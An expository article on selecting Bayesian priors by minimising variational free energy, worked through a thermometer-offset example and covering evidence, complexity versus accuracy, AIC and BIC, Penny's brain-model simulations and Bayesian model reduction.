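# Choosing priors by minimising variational free energy

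## What a prior is and why choosing one is a problem

In Bayesian statistics, a prior is the probability distribution a reasoner assigns to an unknown quantity before taking the data into account. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the data and yields a new distribution, the posterior. The rule works with any prior, sensible or not, and statisticians and philosophers still disagree about how to choose one. One proposal is to choose the prior with the lowest variational free energy, a score that falls as a model fits the data better and rises as the posterior moves further from the prior.

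### Ten readings from a thermometer

Suppose a thermometer reads too high or too low by some constant amount, its offset θ. A technician puts it in a bath whose temperature she knows exactly, takes ten readings, and subtracts the true temperature from each. Every result is the offset plus random noise, and she knows from long use that the noise follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 1 degree. The ten results, together called y, average 0.8 degrees.

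The *likelihood*, p(y | θ), is the probability of these results for a given offset. It peaks at θ = 0.8 and has a standard deviation of about 0.32 degrees (1 divided by the square root of ten). The *prior*, p(θ), has to come from somewhere else. Suppose the technician expects most thermometers of this make to be right to within a degree or so, and chooses a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The product of likelihood and prior is p(y, θ), a joint distribution over the data and their unobserved cause. Friston and Penny (2011) call this a *generative model* in *Post hoc Bayesian model selection*. To generate imaginary data from it, one draws an offset from the prior, then draws ten results around that offset.

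Bayes' rule gives the *posterior*:

p(θ | y) = p(y | θ) p(θ) / p(y)

In this case the posterior is also normal, with mean 0.73 and standard deviation 0.30. The mean is a little below 0.8 because each source of information is weighted by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance. The average of the ten results has a precision of 10 and the prior has a precision of 1, so the posterior mean is (10 × 0.8 + 1 × 0) / 11.

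The denominator, p(y), is the *evidence*, also called the marginal likelihood. It is the probability of the data under the model as a whole, and one gets it by averaging the likelihood over all possible offsets, with the prior as the weights:

p(y) = ∫ p(y | θ) p(θ) dθ

For estimating the offset, the evidence is only a constant that makes the posterior add up to 1. It matters much more for comparing models, where it is usually hard to compute. Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe (2016), in *Variational Inference*, give the example of sorting n observations into K clusters, where the evidence is a sum with one term for each of the Kⁿ possible assignments. With 100 observations and three clusters, the sum has about 5 × 10⁴⁷ terms.

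One more quantity measures how far the data moved the technician's beliefs. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* of a distribution Q from a distribution P is the average of their log ratio under Q:

KL(Q ‖ P) = E_Q[ln Q(θ) − ln P(θ)]

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when Q and P are equal. Its value depends on the order of Q and P, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. The divergence of the technician's posterior from her prior is 1.0, while the divergence of her prior from her posterior is 6.7. The second is larger because the prior spreads probability over offsets that the posterior has all but ruled out. Both values are in *nats*, the unit of information when logarithms are natural, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Differences in log evidence are also measured in nats and can be converted to odds. A difference of 3 nats corresponds to odds of about 20 to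 1, which, according to Friston and Penny, is the usual threshold for preferring one model to another.

### Changing the prior changes the model

The technician chose a standard deviation of 1, but the ten results did not require that choice. The table gives the outcome for the same data under four normal priors, all with mean zero.

| Standard deviation of the prior (degrees) | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation | Log evidence relative to the best of the four (nats) |
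|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no offset possible) | 0 | 0 | −1.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.10 | −1.5 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.32 | −2.0 |

The prior with a standard deviation of 0.1 holds the estimate close to zero and makes an average of 0.8 surprising. The prior with a standard deviation of 10 does not harm the estimate, but it has the lowest evidence in the table because it spreads its predictions for the average over about 20 degrees on either side of zero, leaving little probability near 0.8. A vague prior is therefore not neutral when priors are scored by their evidence. The differences in log evidence are all below 3 nats, so ten readings do not settle which prior to choose.

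The four rows have the same likelihood, but they are different models because they give different probabilities to the same data. Friston, Parr and Zeidman (2018) build a method on this fact in *Bayesian model reduction*. A prior with zero variance fixes a parameter at one value, in effect switching it off, so asking whether the thermometer has an offset means choosing between the first row and one of the others. Many choices about a model's structure are also choices between priors, such as which variables belong in a regression or which connections belong in a network. *From pixels to planning* (2024) describes learning as optimising the posterior over a model's parameters, and model selection as optimising the prior. Not every choice between models is a choice between priors, though. If the technician suspected that the noise was not normal, she would need a different likelihood, which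 she could not get by changing her prior over the offset.

### Three things called "the prior"

So far "the prior" has meant a distribution over the offset, which is a *prior over parameters* inside one model. Its mean and standard deviation are *hyperparameters*, quantities that set its shape.

The technician may be unsure about those as well. She can then put a probability distribution, called a *hyperprior*, over the standard deviation itself. Averaging over the hyperprior gives her a single prior over the offset, usually one with heavier tails. She could instead estimate the standard deviation from her data and treat the estimate as known, which is called *empirical Bayes*. This works best when there are many similar unknowns to learn from. Forty thermometers of the same make would show her how much offsets vary, but one thermometer has only one offset, which is a poor guide to the spread.

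A *prior over models* is the probability she gives to each model before seeing the data. The evidence for the model whose prior has a standard deviation of 1 is 1.7 nats higher than for the model with no offset, a factor of about 5.5. If she thought the two models equally likely beforehand, her odds after the readings are about 5.5 to 1 for the first. But if the maker's records show that nine thermometers in ten leave the factory with no offset, her odds beforehand were 9 to 1 for "no offset". After the ten readings she should still favour "no offset" by about 1.6 to 1, even though the other model has the higher evidence.

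Selecting a prior over parameters by its evidence also means assuming a prior over models. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024) observes that picking the structure with the highest evidence amounts to picking the most probable one under a uniform prior over structures, and that real prior knowledge about structures is generally not uniform.

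Whether a distribution is called a hyperprior or a prior over models depends partly on how the problem is described. If the technician allows only the four standard deviations in the table, a hyperprior over them is the same mathematical object as a prior over four models. The practical difference is whether she averages over the candidates or keeps only the best one.

### The problem of the priors

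Most Bayesians accept two norms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* calls Probabilism and Conditionalization. Probabilism requires degrees of belief to behave like probabilities, so none can be negative and they must add up to 1 over any set of exclusive and exhaustive possibilities. Someone who is 75% confident in a claim and 30% confident in its negation breaks this norm. On the usual assumption about how belief relates to betting, they would pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the claim is true and $30 for a bet that returns $100 if it is false, spending $105 to get back exactly $100. Conditionalization requires a reasoner who learns something to lower the probability of every possibility that conflicts with it to zero and scale up the rest by a common factor, which preserves their ratios.

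These norms determine how beliefs fit together and how they change, but not where they start. Suppose an observer has seen a hundred ravens, all of them black. Some coherent priors make her more confident that the next one will be black, while others leave her confidence unchanged or even lower it. Someone who never generalises from experience can satisfy both norms. In the thermometer example, the four priors in the table all satisfy the norms, yet they lead to estimates from 0 to 0.80. *The problem of the priors* is the question of what else, if anything, should constrain a starting point.

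Subjective Bayesians answer that nothing else should. Their usual reply to the objection that this permits any prior is that people who share data come to agree, and several theorems establish this under certain conditions. With 10,000 readings averaging 0.8, the technician would estimate the offset at 0.79 or 0.80 from any of the three priors that allow one. This defence is weaker than it looks, because the estimate from the prior that allows no offset stays at zero and the theorems do not establish how long agreement will take. More data also make the choice of a broad prior almost irrelevant for estimating a quantity, but the choice still matters for comparing models because its effect on the evidence does not fade in the same way. After 10,000 readings, the log evidence for the prior with a standard deviation of 10 is still 2 nats below that for the prior with a standard deviation of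 1, because the ratio of their evidences settles at the ratio of the two prior densities at the true offset.

Objective Bayesians want priors that are free from bias, and their traditional rule is the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities that the evidence does not distinguish. But the result depends on how one divides up the possibilities. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts from Bas van Fraassen, all we know about a square is that its side is between 1 and 4 centimetres long. If we spread belief evenly over the length, the probability that the side is under 2 centimetres is 1/3. If we spread it evenly over the area, which runs from 1 to 16 square centimetres, the probability of the same squares is 1/5. The technician would face the same problem when choosing a hyperprior, since one that is flat over the standard deviation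 is not flat over the variance. More refined rules, such as maximum entropy, reference priors and universal priors, are attempts to improve on the principle of indifference.

A third approach is to put requirements on posteriors and work backwards to the priors that meet them, as Lin (2025) proposes in *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?*. One such requirement is that, if all ravens are black, confidence in that generalisation should approach certainty as we observe more black ravens. A prior that gives the generalisation zero probability is coherent but fails this requirement, because no number of black ravens can raise that probability. This approach judges a prior by the posteriors it would produce across many possible sequences of observations.

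### The proposal and where it came from

Choosing a prior by free energy means judging it by the one data set that was observed. Da Costa and colleagues describe the basic step, which is to fix the likelihood, define a family of priors with hyperparameters λ, and choose the λ that gives the data the highest probability. When this probability, called the evidence, is too hard to compute, the method minimises variational free energy instead. Variational free energy is an upper bound on the negative log evidence and equals complexity minus accuracy. For the thermometer, with the prior's mean held at zero, the best standard deviation is 0.73 degrees. Its log evidence is only 0.06 nats higher than that of a standard deviation of 1, so the data give little reason to choose it over 1. Da Costa and colleagues advise using the method only when there are enough data to avoid overfitting.

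Choosing a prior by minimising free energy fits poorly with the definition of a prior as what one believes before seeing the data. In *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993), Hinton and van Camp used the training data to set the mean and variance of the prior over a neural network's weights, and remarked, "This is a funny kind of prior!" They saw that a hyperprior would make sense of this in Bayesian terms, but they did not use one in practice.

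Their paper is an early example of variational inference, which replaces an intractable posterior with the closest member of a simpler family, turning a hard integral into an optimisation problem. Blei and colleagues trace these methods to a 1987 procedure by Peterson and Anderson, also for a neural network. In *A View of the EM Algorithm*, work that first appeared in 1993, Neal and Hinton showed that a standard way of fitting models with unobserved variables maximises a function resembling negative free energy. *The Helmholtz Machine* (1995), by Dayan, Hinton and colleagues, applied the same kind of bound to networks that learn generative models. Brain imaging researchers later needed to compare many priors because they had large numbers of candidate models of how brain regions influence one another. Friston and Penny showed in 2011 how to score thousands of these models after fitting only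 one. *Comparing Dynamic Causal Models using AIC, BIC and Free Energy* (Penny, 2012) tested free energy against two older criteria that penalise a model by its number of parameters. In 2018, Friston and colleagues described Friston and Penny's scoring method as routine in neuroscience. Recent work applies it to simulated agents. In *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025), an agent chooses where to look partly to find out which of several models is right.

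Many readers know the term "variational free energy" from neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, which holds that anything that remains distinct from its surroundings behaves as if it were minimising it, and so as if it were inferring the causes of what affects it. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) compare the principle to that of least action in physics, which is a general description and not a falsifiable theory. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who doubts that the principle can support a theory of the mind, points out in *The lure of free energy* that Friston took the term from variational Bayesian statistics. The statistical method does not need the principle, and Hinton and van Camp were fitting priors to data more than a decade before Friston proposed it.

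## How free energy weighs complexity against accuracy

The evidence is usually too hard to compute, so variational methods adjust a simpler distribution, Q(θ), until it is as close to the posterior as its form allows. They do this by minimising the variational free energy, F, which then serves as a score for the model.

### Two ways to write free energy

Free energy compares Q with the joint distribution of data and parameters:

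F = E_Q[ln Q(θ) − ln p(y, θ)]

This definition contains only distributions that the modeller has chosen, not the evidence or the posterior. Factorising the joint distribution in two ways shows what F measures.

It is equal to the posterior times the evidence, p(θ | y) p(y). The evidence does not depend on θ, so it comes out of the average:

F = −ln p(y) + KL(Q ‖ p(θ | y))

F cannot fall below the negative log evidence, −ln p(y), because a KL divergence is never negative, and F equals that value only when Q is the exact posterior. For a given model and data set, −ln p(y) is fixed, so any change to Q that lowers F must reduce its divergence from the posterior, even though nobody has computed the posterior. The remaining divergence is the approximation error, which can distort comparisons between models when it is large. *An introduction to thermodynamic integration and application to dynamic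 causal models* writes this error as a separate term.

The joint distribution is also equal to the likelihood times the prior, p(y | θ) p(θ). This gives the other form:

F = KL(Q ‖ p(θ)) − E_Q[ln p(y | θ)]

Variational free energy is *complexity* minus *accuracy*. Complexity is the divergence of the approximate posterior Q from the prior, and accuracy is the log likelihood averaged over Q. Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Active inference on discrete state-spaces*, describe an explanation with low complexity as one that assumes little beyond the prior. If Q is the exact posterior, then ln p(y) = accuracy − complexity exactly.

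The name "free energy" comes from physics, where it means energy minus a term proportional to entropy. If we call −ln p(y, θ) the energy, F is the average energy under Q minus the entropy of Q. If two distributions have the same average energy, the more spread-out one has the lower free energy.

Papers differ on the sign of free energy. With the definition above, lower is better. Machine learning researchers often maximise −F and call it the evidence lower bound (ELBO), while many neuroimaging papers maximise the same quantity and call it "free energy". For example, *A primer on Variational Laplace (VL)* (Zeidman, Friston and Parr, 2023) compares two explanations of why attention increases the response of V5, a brain area sensitive to visual motion. The free energy is −3277.61 if attention acts on the connection from the primary visual cortex and −3294.20 if it acts on the connection from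 the parietal cortex. Higher is better under the paper's convention, so the data favour the first explanation by more than 15 nats, but a reader who expected to minimise free energy would choose the second.

### Ten readings that average half a degree

Suppose the technician tests a second thermometer of the same make. The noise again has a variance of 1, and ten readings average 0.5 degrees too high. She compares a model in which the offset is exactly 0 with a freer one in which the offset has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1.

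The log likelihood of an offset θ is −5(0.5 − θ)², plus a constant that is the same for both models. If the offset is exactly 0, there is nothing to learn, so the complexity is zero and the accuracy is −1.25 plus the constant.

In the freer model, the posterior has mean 0.4545 and variance 0.0909. The log likelihood averaged over this posterior is −5 × (0.0455² + 0.0909), or −0.465, plus the constant, so the accuracy is 0.785 nats higher than in the model with no offset. The complexity is 0.848 nats. The freer model therefore has the higher free energy by 0.063 nats, which corresponds to odds of about 1.07 to 1 in favour of the model with no offset, so the data barely distinguish the two.

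The complexity comes from the general formula for two normal distributions. With prior mean μ and variance v, and posterior mean m and variance s,

complexity = ½ [(m − μ)²/v + s/v − 1 + ln(v/s)]

The first term depends on how far the mean has moved, in units of the prior's standard deviation, and the others on how much the distribution has narrowed. In this example the move contributes 0.103 nats and the narrowing 0.744. For k parameters with prior covariance matrix C and posterior covariance matrix S, the formula becomes

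complexity = ½ [(m − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (m − μ) + tr(C⁻¹S) − k + ln(|C|/|S|)]

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and |·| is its determinant, which grows with the volume that a distribution covers.

With ten readings, the freer model is better once the average exceeds about 0.514 degrees, but its advantage reaches 3 nats only when the average is about 0.96. At an average of 1.5, the complexity doubles to 1.67 nats, but the accuracy gain rises to 10.70, so the freer model is better by 9 nats.

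The same trade-off determines the best Q within the freer model. The table lists four candidates for Q, with their accuracy and free energy relative to the model with no offset.

| Q(θ) | Complexity | Accuracy | Free energy | Divergence from the exact posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prior (mean 0, variance 1) | 0 | −5.000 | 5.000 | 4.937 |
| Near-certainty (mean 0.5, variance 0.001) | 3.079 | 1.245 | 1.834 | 1.772 |
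| The data alone (mean 0.5, variance 0.1) | 0.826 | 0.750 | 0.076 | 0.014 |
| The exact posterior (mean 0.4545, variance 0.0909) | 0.848 | 0.785 | 0.063 | 0 |

In every row, free energy equals complexity minus accuracy, and also equals 0.063 plus the divergence in the last column. Keeping the prior makes complexity zero but fits the data poorly. Near-certainty about the best-fitting value gives the highest accuracy, but its complexity is more than three times that of the exact posterior.

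*The Bayesian view of DESI DR2 with unimpeded* (2026), a comparison of cosmological models, describes the penalty as proportional to the information gained from the data. This doesn't make a model worse for learning from the data, because moving from the prior to the posterior within a model always lowers free energy, by 4.937 nats in the table. The penalty matters when comparing models. If two models reach the same accuracy, the one that revises its prior less has the lower free energy.

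### The Occam factor

*Model Comparison and Occam's Razor* (MacKay, 2003) explained the same penalty with an approximation before the exact split was widely used. The evidence is roughly the likelihood at the best-fitting parameters multiplied by an *Occam factor*. For one parameter with a uniform prior, this factor is the posterior width divided by the prior width, which is the fraction of the prior range that remains plausible after seeing the data.

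MacKay's example is a picture of a tree with part of a box visible on each side of the trunk. There could be one box behind the tree, or two that happen to have the same height and colour. Both models fit the picture perfectly. If the picture allows 20 distinguishable heights and 16 colours, the matches multiply the evidence for two boxes by 1/20 and 1/16. Two more factors, of about 1/2 each, apply because both boxes must have an edge hidden by the trunk. Together, the four factors favour a single box by about 1,000 to 1. MacKay gives the two models equal prior probability, so this result does not require a prior preference for simple explanations.

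*The exact form of the 'Ockham factor' in model selection* (2019) objects that an approximation of this kind only suggests that the evidence is a fit minus a penalty. The objection is fair, but the exact identity answers it. It follows from rearranging Bayes' rule:

ln p(y) = ln p(y | θ) − ln[p(θ | y) / p(θ)]

This equation holds at every value of θ, as *Consistency of standard cosmologies using Bayesian model comparison and tension quantification* (2026) points out. Averaging both sides over the posterior gives accuracy minus complexity. One could equally well evaluate both terms at a single value of θ.

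Penny evaluates accuracy at the posterior mean instead of averaging it over the posterior. In the technician's example, his formulas give an accuracy gain of 1.240 and a complexity of 1.302, where averaging gave 0.785 and 0.848. Averaging lowers both terms by 0.4545 (which equals the posterior mean only by coincidence), so the difference between them is still 0.063. Zeidman and colleagues derive the corresponding cancellation for any number of parameters under the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a normal distribution centred on its peak. Only the totals are comparable between the two methods, so a complexity of 1.3 in one paper may be the same as 0.85 in another.

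MacKay and Penny use the term "Occam factor" differently. For a normal posterior, MacKay's factor is a multiplier, 0.27 in this example, and its negative logarithm, 1.302, is what Penny calls complexity. Penny uses "Occam factor" for only one part of the complexity, ½ ln(|C|/|S|), which is 1.199 here.

### Complexity does not count parameters

Suppose the technician now treats the offset as the sum of two errors, one from the sensor and one from the display. She gives each a normal prior with mean 0 and variance ½, so their sum has the same prior as before. The model now has twice as many parameters, but because the readings depend only on the sum, its complexity is still 0.848 nats and its evidence is unchanged.

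The data constrain the sum of the two errors but not how that sum is divided between them. The variance of each error therefore falls only from 0.50 to 0.27, but the two become strongly correlated (−0.83), because for a given sum, if one is larger, the other must be smaller. Of the 1.199 nats that come from the shrinking volume, 0.606 comes from the lower variances and 0.593 from the correlation. Penny explains that, in general, correlation between parameters raises complexity while the larger uncertainty about each one lowers it, so a redundant parameter may hardly change free energy.

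A parameter that the data do not inform at all has no effect on free energy, provided it is independent of the other parameters. Its posterior equals its prior, so it adds no complexity, and it does not improve the fit. Hergt, Handley and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian evidence for the tensor-to-scalar ratio r and neutrino masses m_ν*, call this widely unappreciated. *Bayes in the sky* (2008) gives the example of a model whose three parameters are a signal's average level and the size and phase of its ripple. If the measurements are too coarse to reveal the ripple, the model's effective complexity is closer to one.

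Hergt and colleagues also show how much the penalty for one parameter can vary with its prior. They tested whether to add gravitational waves from the early universe to the standard cosmological model. The added parameter, r, is the strength of these waves relative to other early disturbances, and the data give only an upper limit on it. The evidence was about 20 to 1 against adding r when the prior was spread evenly over r, but the two models were about equally likely when it was spread evenly over the logarithm of r. The logarithmic prior puts most of its probability on values too small to distinguish from zero with these data, so the data rule out much less of it.

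The way researchers code their inputs can affect complexity. *A tutorial on group effective connectivity analysis, part 1* (Zeidman, Jafarian and colleagues, 2019) advises subtracting the mean from the experimental inputs to a brain model, partly because the connection strengths can then stay closer to their prior mean of zero.

To estimate how many parameters the data constrain, Hergt and colleagues use twice the posterior variance of the log likelihood instead of complexity. This is 0.86 for the technician's ten readings. With 1,000 readings and the same average, it would be 1.00, because there is only one parameter to constrain. Complexity would rise from 0.85 to 3.08 nats, because the posterior would be much narrower, and more data could always narrow it further.

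A difference in free energy also does not show whether complexity or accuracy caused it. Zeidman and colleagues simulated data in which the first half was noisier than the second, then fitted models with one, two and three noise levels. The two-level model was best, by 58 nats over the one-level model and 25 over the three-level model. They attribute the 25-nat difference to the added complexity of the three-level model, which they say would otherwise have fitted best. This explanation is doubtful because the three levels applied to successive thirds of the data, so the middle third had to use one level for both noisy and quiet readings. Using one level for the whole series made the simplest model about 58 nats worse, so doing so for a third of the series should make a model about 19 nats worse. Poor fit therefore probably accounts for most of the 25 nats. Checking this would require reporting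 complexity and accuracy separately.

### Two criteria that do count parameters

Computing free energy requires a posterior, or at least an approximation to one. Two older criteria need only the fit and the number of parameters. On the scale of log evidence, the scores for a model with k parameters and N data points are:

Akaike information criterion (AIC) = accuracy − k

Bayesian information criterion (BIC) = accuracy − (k/2) ln N

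Statisticians usually multiply both by −2, so that lower is better, and measure the fit by the model's maximum likelihood, whereas Penny uses the likelihood at the posterior mean.

AIC estimates how well a model will predict new data and was never meant to approximate the evidence. BIC does approximate the log evidence, and Penny describes it as free energy without the terms that do not grow with the number of data points. BIC and free energy agree when the data are unlimited, the prior is flat and the approximate posterior is exact. *Exploring the SMEFT landscape* (2026), a study of how to find signs of new particles, treats both criteria as heuristics and adopts BIC partly because its stronger penalty leads to fewer false discoveries.

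The table applies them to the technician's ten readings. Positive numbers favour allowing an offset.

| Model compared with "no offset" | Log evidence | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One offset | −0.063 | 0.240 | 0.088 |
| The same offset as a sum of two errors | −0.063 | −0.760 | −1.063 |

For a single offset, all three scores are close to zero. BIC is close to the log evidence partly because the technician's prior has the same variance as a single reading, so it carries as much information as one. Describing the offset as a sum of two errors doesn't change the model's predictions, but it lowers AIC by 1 nat and BIC by 1.15 nats.

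The problem with the second row also arises in much larger models. In a *singular* model, different parameter values can give the same predictions, as when one error grows and the other shrinks by the same amount. *Non-Equilibrium Model Selection via Finite-Time Thermodynamics* (2026) notes that BIC's reasoning fails for such models, which include modern neural networks, and that the real log canonical threshold should replace k/2. For the sum of two errors this threshold is ½, the same as for a single offset, so the corrected penalty no longer depends on how the technician describes the offset.

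### Tests on simulated brain data

Penny compared the three scores on simulated data, where he knew which model was right. In each test he used a full model and a nested one, which is the full model with some parameters fixed at zero.

Penny's first test used linear regression models based on a brain-imaging study in which people saw familiar and unfamiliar faces, each shown twice. This gave four conditions with three regressors each, so the full model had 12. The nested model left out one condition and had 9. For each simulated data set, he drew the regression coefficients from their prior, computed the signal and added noise. He then fitted both models and averaged the results over 1,000 data sets at each signal-to-noise ratio.

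When the signal was almost absent, free energy favoured neither model, while AIC and BIC favoured the nested model even if the full one had generated the data. Without a signal the extra regressors cannot improve the fit, so the models' scores differ only by the penalty, which is 3 nats for AIC and, with the 351 scans in Penny's series, 8.8 nats for BIC. Both differences meet the usual 3-nat threshold for clear evidence, although the data contain almost no evidence. This bias disappeared when the signal was stronger.

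Penny also varied the number of data points from 32 to 512 at a fixed signal-to-noise ratio of 0.5. When the full model was true, free energy and AIC performed similarly, with free energy slightly better on small data sets and AIC slightly better on large ones, while BIC tended to favour the nested model. When the nested model was true, free energy and BIC favoured it more strongly as the data increased, but AIC did not, because its penalty does not grow with the number of data points. BIC should approach free energy as data accumulate, but the two still differed at 512 points, which Penny estimates is about the most one scanning session can provide.

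The second test used *dynamic causal models*, which describe how brain regions influence one another over time. Penny compared two versions of a published model of three regions that respond to speech, here called P, F and A. Both versions let intelligible speech strengthen the connection from P to F, and the full version also let it strengthen the one from P to A. He simulated 50 data sets at each signal-to-noise ratio and reported medians because the results varied more than in the regressions. When the full model had generated the data, only free energy identified it, and AIC and BIC failed even with a strong signal.

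To find out why, Penny broke the scores down by region and by connection. The nested model fitted almost as well as the full one because it could send the effect of speech to A through F. This required a connection strength from F to A of about 1.5, compared with about 0.3 in the full model. The prior for this connection was centred close to zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, so a strength of 1.5 is three standard deviations out. By the formula for normal distributions, that distance adds about 4.5 nats to complexity, compared with about 0.2 for a strength of 0.3. AIC and BIC subtract the same amount for a connection whatever its strength, so their scores left out the main difference between the models.

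How well these results apply to real data depends on how Penny made the simulations. Most importantly, he drew the parameters that varied from the same priors he later used to score the models. In the regressions he also treated the noise variance as known, which makes free energy exactly equal to the negative log evidence. Under these conditions, if each model generates half the data sets, no rule for choosing between the two models can make fewer errors on average than picking the one with the higher evidence. The regressions therefore measure how far AIC and BIC fall short of the best possible rule when the priors are right, but they do not test what happens when the priors are wrong.

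The brain-connectivity test is more informative because free energy was only an approximation there and could have failed, but the test also favoured the priors. Penny drew the strengths of the speech effects from their prior, made them all positive, and kept every other parameter at values estimated from one person's scan. The true connection from F to A was therefore well within its prior range. If connections as strong as 1.5 were common in real brains, the same 4.5 nats would count against a correct model. Penny also cautions that AIC and BIC can detect the fuller model in other cases, as they had in his earlier work.

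On the real scan, the free energies of the two models differed by only 0.11 nats, far too little to choose between them. In simulations where the nested model was true, the difference in its favour did not reach 3 nats until the signal-to-noise ratio was 10, fifty times that of the scan. When the difference is too small to decide, Penny recommends the simpler model. He presents this rule as separate from the complexity penalty already included in free energy.

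Penny and his colleagues had earlier recommended using AIC and BIC together because they worried that free energy depends on the chosen prior variances. The simulations do not remove that worry, since those variances set the penalty that decided the second test. Penny had compared only two models, and he suggested that future work estimate the prior variances from data by searching over a continuous range.

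## Comparing many priors after fitting one model

Searching over prior variances, as Penny suggested, would be slow if every new prior required a new fit. One model of brain connectivity can take minutes to fit, and eight brain regions allow about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations of present and absent connections. *Bayesian model reduction* makes these searches much faster. An analyst fits one model with a broad prior, then uses its posterior to work out what the evidence would have been under other priors.

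### From the old posterior to the new evidence

When fitting a model, an analyst keeps the prior fixed and searches for the posterior. In Bayesian model reduction, the analyst instead keeps the data and the likelihood fixed and searches for a prior with lower free energy.

Call the original prior p(θ) and the new one p̃(θ). Both have the same likelihood, so Bayes' rule gives

p(θ | y) p(y) = p(y | θ) p(θ)

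p̃(θ | y) p̃(y) = p(y | θ) p̃(θ)

Dividing the second equation by the first cancels the likelihood. Multiplying by the old posterior, p(θ | y), and integrating over θ then removes the new posterior, which must integrate to 1. What remains is

p̃(y) / p(y) = ∫ p(θ | y) [p̃(θ) / p(θ)] dθ

The ratio of the two evidences is the average ratio of the new prior to the old one, with the old posterior as the weights. A new prior therefore gains evidence by moving probability towards values that the data have left plausible. If Q approximates the old posterior, the new free energy is

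F̃ ≈ F − ln E_Q[p̃(θ) / p(θ)]

The same equations give the new posterior, which is the old posterior multiplied by the ratio of the new prior to the old one and rescaled so that it integrates to 1.

For normal distributions the average has a closed form. Let the old prior have mean μ and variance v, and the old posterior mean m and variance s, with a tilde marking the new versions. Then

1/s̃ = 1/s + 1/ṽ − 1/v

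m̃ = s̃ (m/s + μ̃/ṽ − μ/v)

ln p̃(y) − ln p(y) = ½ ln[v s̃ / (ṽ s)] − ½ (m²/s + μ̃²/ṽ − μ²/v − m̃²/s̃)

With several parameters, covariance matrices and their determinants replace the variances.

For the second thermometer, a prior with mean 0 and variance 1 gave the offset a posterior mean of 0.4545 and variance of 0.0909. If the technician wants to try a prior with a standard deviation of half a degree (variance 0.25) instead, she can use the formulas without returning to the ten readings. They give a posterior with mean 0.357 and variance 0.071, and a log evidence 0.329 nats higher.

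*Active inference and artificial reasoning* describes this kind of selection as choosing the prior that diverges least from the posterior once all the data are in. The smaller divergence accounts for only part of the gain. If Q stays at the old posterior, accuracy cannot change, and the new prior lowers complexity from 0.848 to 0.601 nats, a gain of 0.247. Moving Q to the new posterior gains the other 0.082. This second step matters most when the new prior fixes a parameter at one value, because the old posterior then diverges infinitely from the new prior, even though the evidence for the new prior may be higher.

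### The Savage–Dickey ratio

If the new prior puts all its probability on a single value θ₀, the average reduces to an older result, the *Savage–Dickey density ratio*:

p̃(y) / p(y) = p(θ₀ | y) / p(θ₀)

The analyst only has to compare the posterior and prior densities at θ₀. In the technician's case, the prior density at zero is 0.399 and the posterior density is 0.425. The ratio is 1.065, or 0.063 nats in favour of "no offset", the same as the earlier result from complexity and accuracy. The posterior has moved away from zero, but it has also become narrower and taller, and the two effects almost cancel.

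When the model has other parameters, the densities are those of the tested parameter alone. *Efficient Posterior Probability Mapping Using Savage-Dickey Ratios* adds the condition that the two models have the same prior over their shared parameters. Otherwise, the ratio needs a correction.

### Ruling out an outcome

The same method works for counts. A *Dirichlet distribution* is a common prior over the probabilities of several outcomes. Its parameters, a, act like counts of imaginary earlier observations, so the posterior counts b are a plus the real counts. For new prior counts ã, the new posterior counts are b̃ = b + ã − a, and Friston and colleagues give the change in log evidence as

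ln p̃(y) − ln p(y) = ln B(a) − ln B(ã) + ln B(b̃) − ln B(b)

Here B is the multivariate beta function, the product of the gamma functions of the counts divided by the gamma function of their sum.

Suppose a process has two possible outcomes, and all nine observations so far are of the first. A uniform prior has counts (1, 1), so the posterior counts are (10, 1). Under this prior, the first observation had probability 1/2, the second 2/3, and so on up to 9/10, so the data have probability 1/10. A prior that rules out the second outcome gives the same data a probability of 1, so its log evidence is higher by ln 10, or 2.30 nats. This is below the usual threshold of 3 nats, which would take 20 observations, all of the first outcome.

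One observation of the second outcome would reduce the evidence for the restrictive prior to zero, and no later data could restore it. Giving the second outcome a small count is less drastic. With a count of 0.01, the gain after nine observations of the first outcome is 2.27 nats, and observing the second outcome on the tenth turns it into a deficit of 2.24 nats. *Cognitive behavior emerging in mechanical systems through reservoir encoding and active inference* (2026) uses small counts to score 210 reduced versions of a model learned from a physical system.

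### Searching thousands of models

The procedure has four steps:

1. Fit a full model whose prior allows every parameter value that any of the candidates allows.
2. Write each candidate as a new prior, for example by setting the variance of some parameters to zero.
3. Compute the new posterior and the change in free energy for each candidate.
4. Rank the candidates, then refit some of them to check that their free energies are close to the predicted ones.

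Friston and Penny demonstrated the method on a regression. They generated 16 data points by adding up four random regressors and noise, then fitted a model that contained these four and eight irrelevant ones. Each coefficient had a normal prior with mean zero and a variance of either 8, which leaves the regressor in, or 0, which takes it out. With two options for each of the 12 coefficients, there are 2¹², or 4,096, possible models. After a single fit of the full model, scoring all of them took under a second.

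The model with the highest evidence was the true one, which had all four real regressors and none of the others. Its estimates of the four coefficients were closer to the true values than the full model's. But its posterior probability was only a little over 50%, assuming all the models were equally probable beforehand. The test was easy, as Friston and Penny acknowledge. It used one simulated data set in which every real coefficient was 1 and the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.7.

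In 2018 Friston and colleagues tried a harder version with ten irrelevant regressors and ten real ones, whose coefficients they drew at random. The search removed all the irrelevant regressors, but also a real one whose effect was too small to detect in the noise. In a simulated network of eight nodes, it recovered every connection except one, which it dropped because another input to the same node already explained that node's activity. The method finds the simplest model that accounts for the data, which may be simpler than the process that produced them.

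Their third example was a clustering problem. The data came from five clusters and the full model had eight. The search ended with five, but the last step, from six to five, came from a separate rule that merged clusters less than 3 nats apart. The example therefore does not show that evidence alone would have found the right number.

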